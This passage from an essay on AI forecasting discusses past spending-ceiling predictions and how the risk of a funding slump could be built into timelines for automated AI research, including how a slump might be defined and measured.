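CSET wrote before AI laboratories had much revenue. A training budget that looked unaffordable in 2022 became a reasonable investment once the resulting model could attract enough paying customers. Anyone who predicts a ceiling on spending is therefore also predicting, perhaps unknowingly, how much AI will earn.

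Forecast limits on spending for a single training run have held up better. Apple made a profit of $99.8 billion in its 2022 financial year, so a forecaster in 2023 could reasonably have doubted that any company would spend more than $10 to $20 billion on one model. A three-month run on Nesov's 2028 system would still cost slightly less than that.

CSET's warning was premature, but later ones could still be right. CSET judged what developers could manage when their AI budgets were tiny compared with the economy, whereas the slowdown Nesov expects after 2028 would start from very large budgets.

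### Forecasting through a slump

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. It also warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if AI earns too little, and such a cut is one way progress could slow.

To include the risk of a funding slump in a forecast, a forecaster needs both the probability of a slump and the delay it would cause. For example, if a slump had a 30% chance of happening and would delay AI by three years, the average delay would be about 11 months. But if the forecaster has already allowed for bad years by assuming slower average growth than in the recent boom, adding 11 months would count the same risk twice.

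A reader of Todd's essay on a possible crash in AI shares thinks it obvious that his timelines would lengthen if the bubble burst. The surveys do not measure by how much, because neither asked about a future drop in funding. AI Impacts asked about less money in the past, and Baum and colleagues asked about more money in the future.

A forecasting panel could give two dates for automated AI research, one if a slump occurs by 2028 and one if it doesn't. The definition of a slump would matter greatly. In late 2026, AI shares fell steeply while the largest companies kept to their spending plans, so a definition based on share prices could include a year in which laboratories received all the chips they had ordered. Spending on chips would be a better measure, but it could fall because chips got cheaper. The most informative measure would be the amount of compute that laboratories install.
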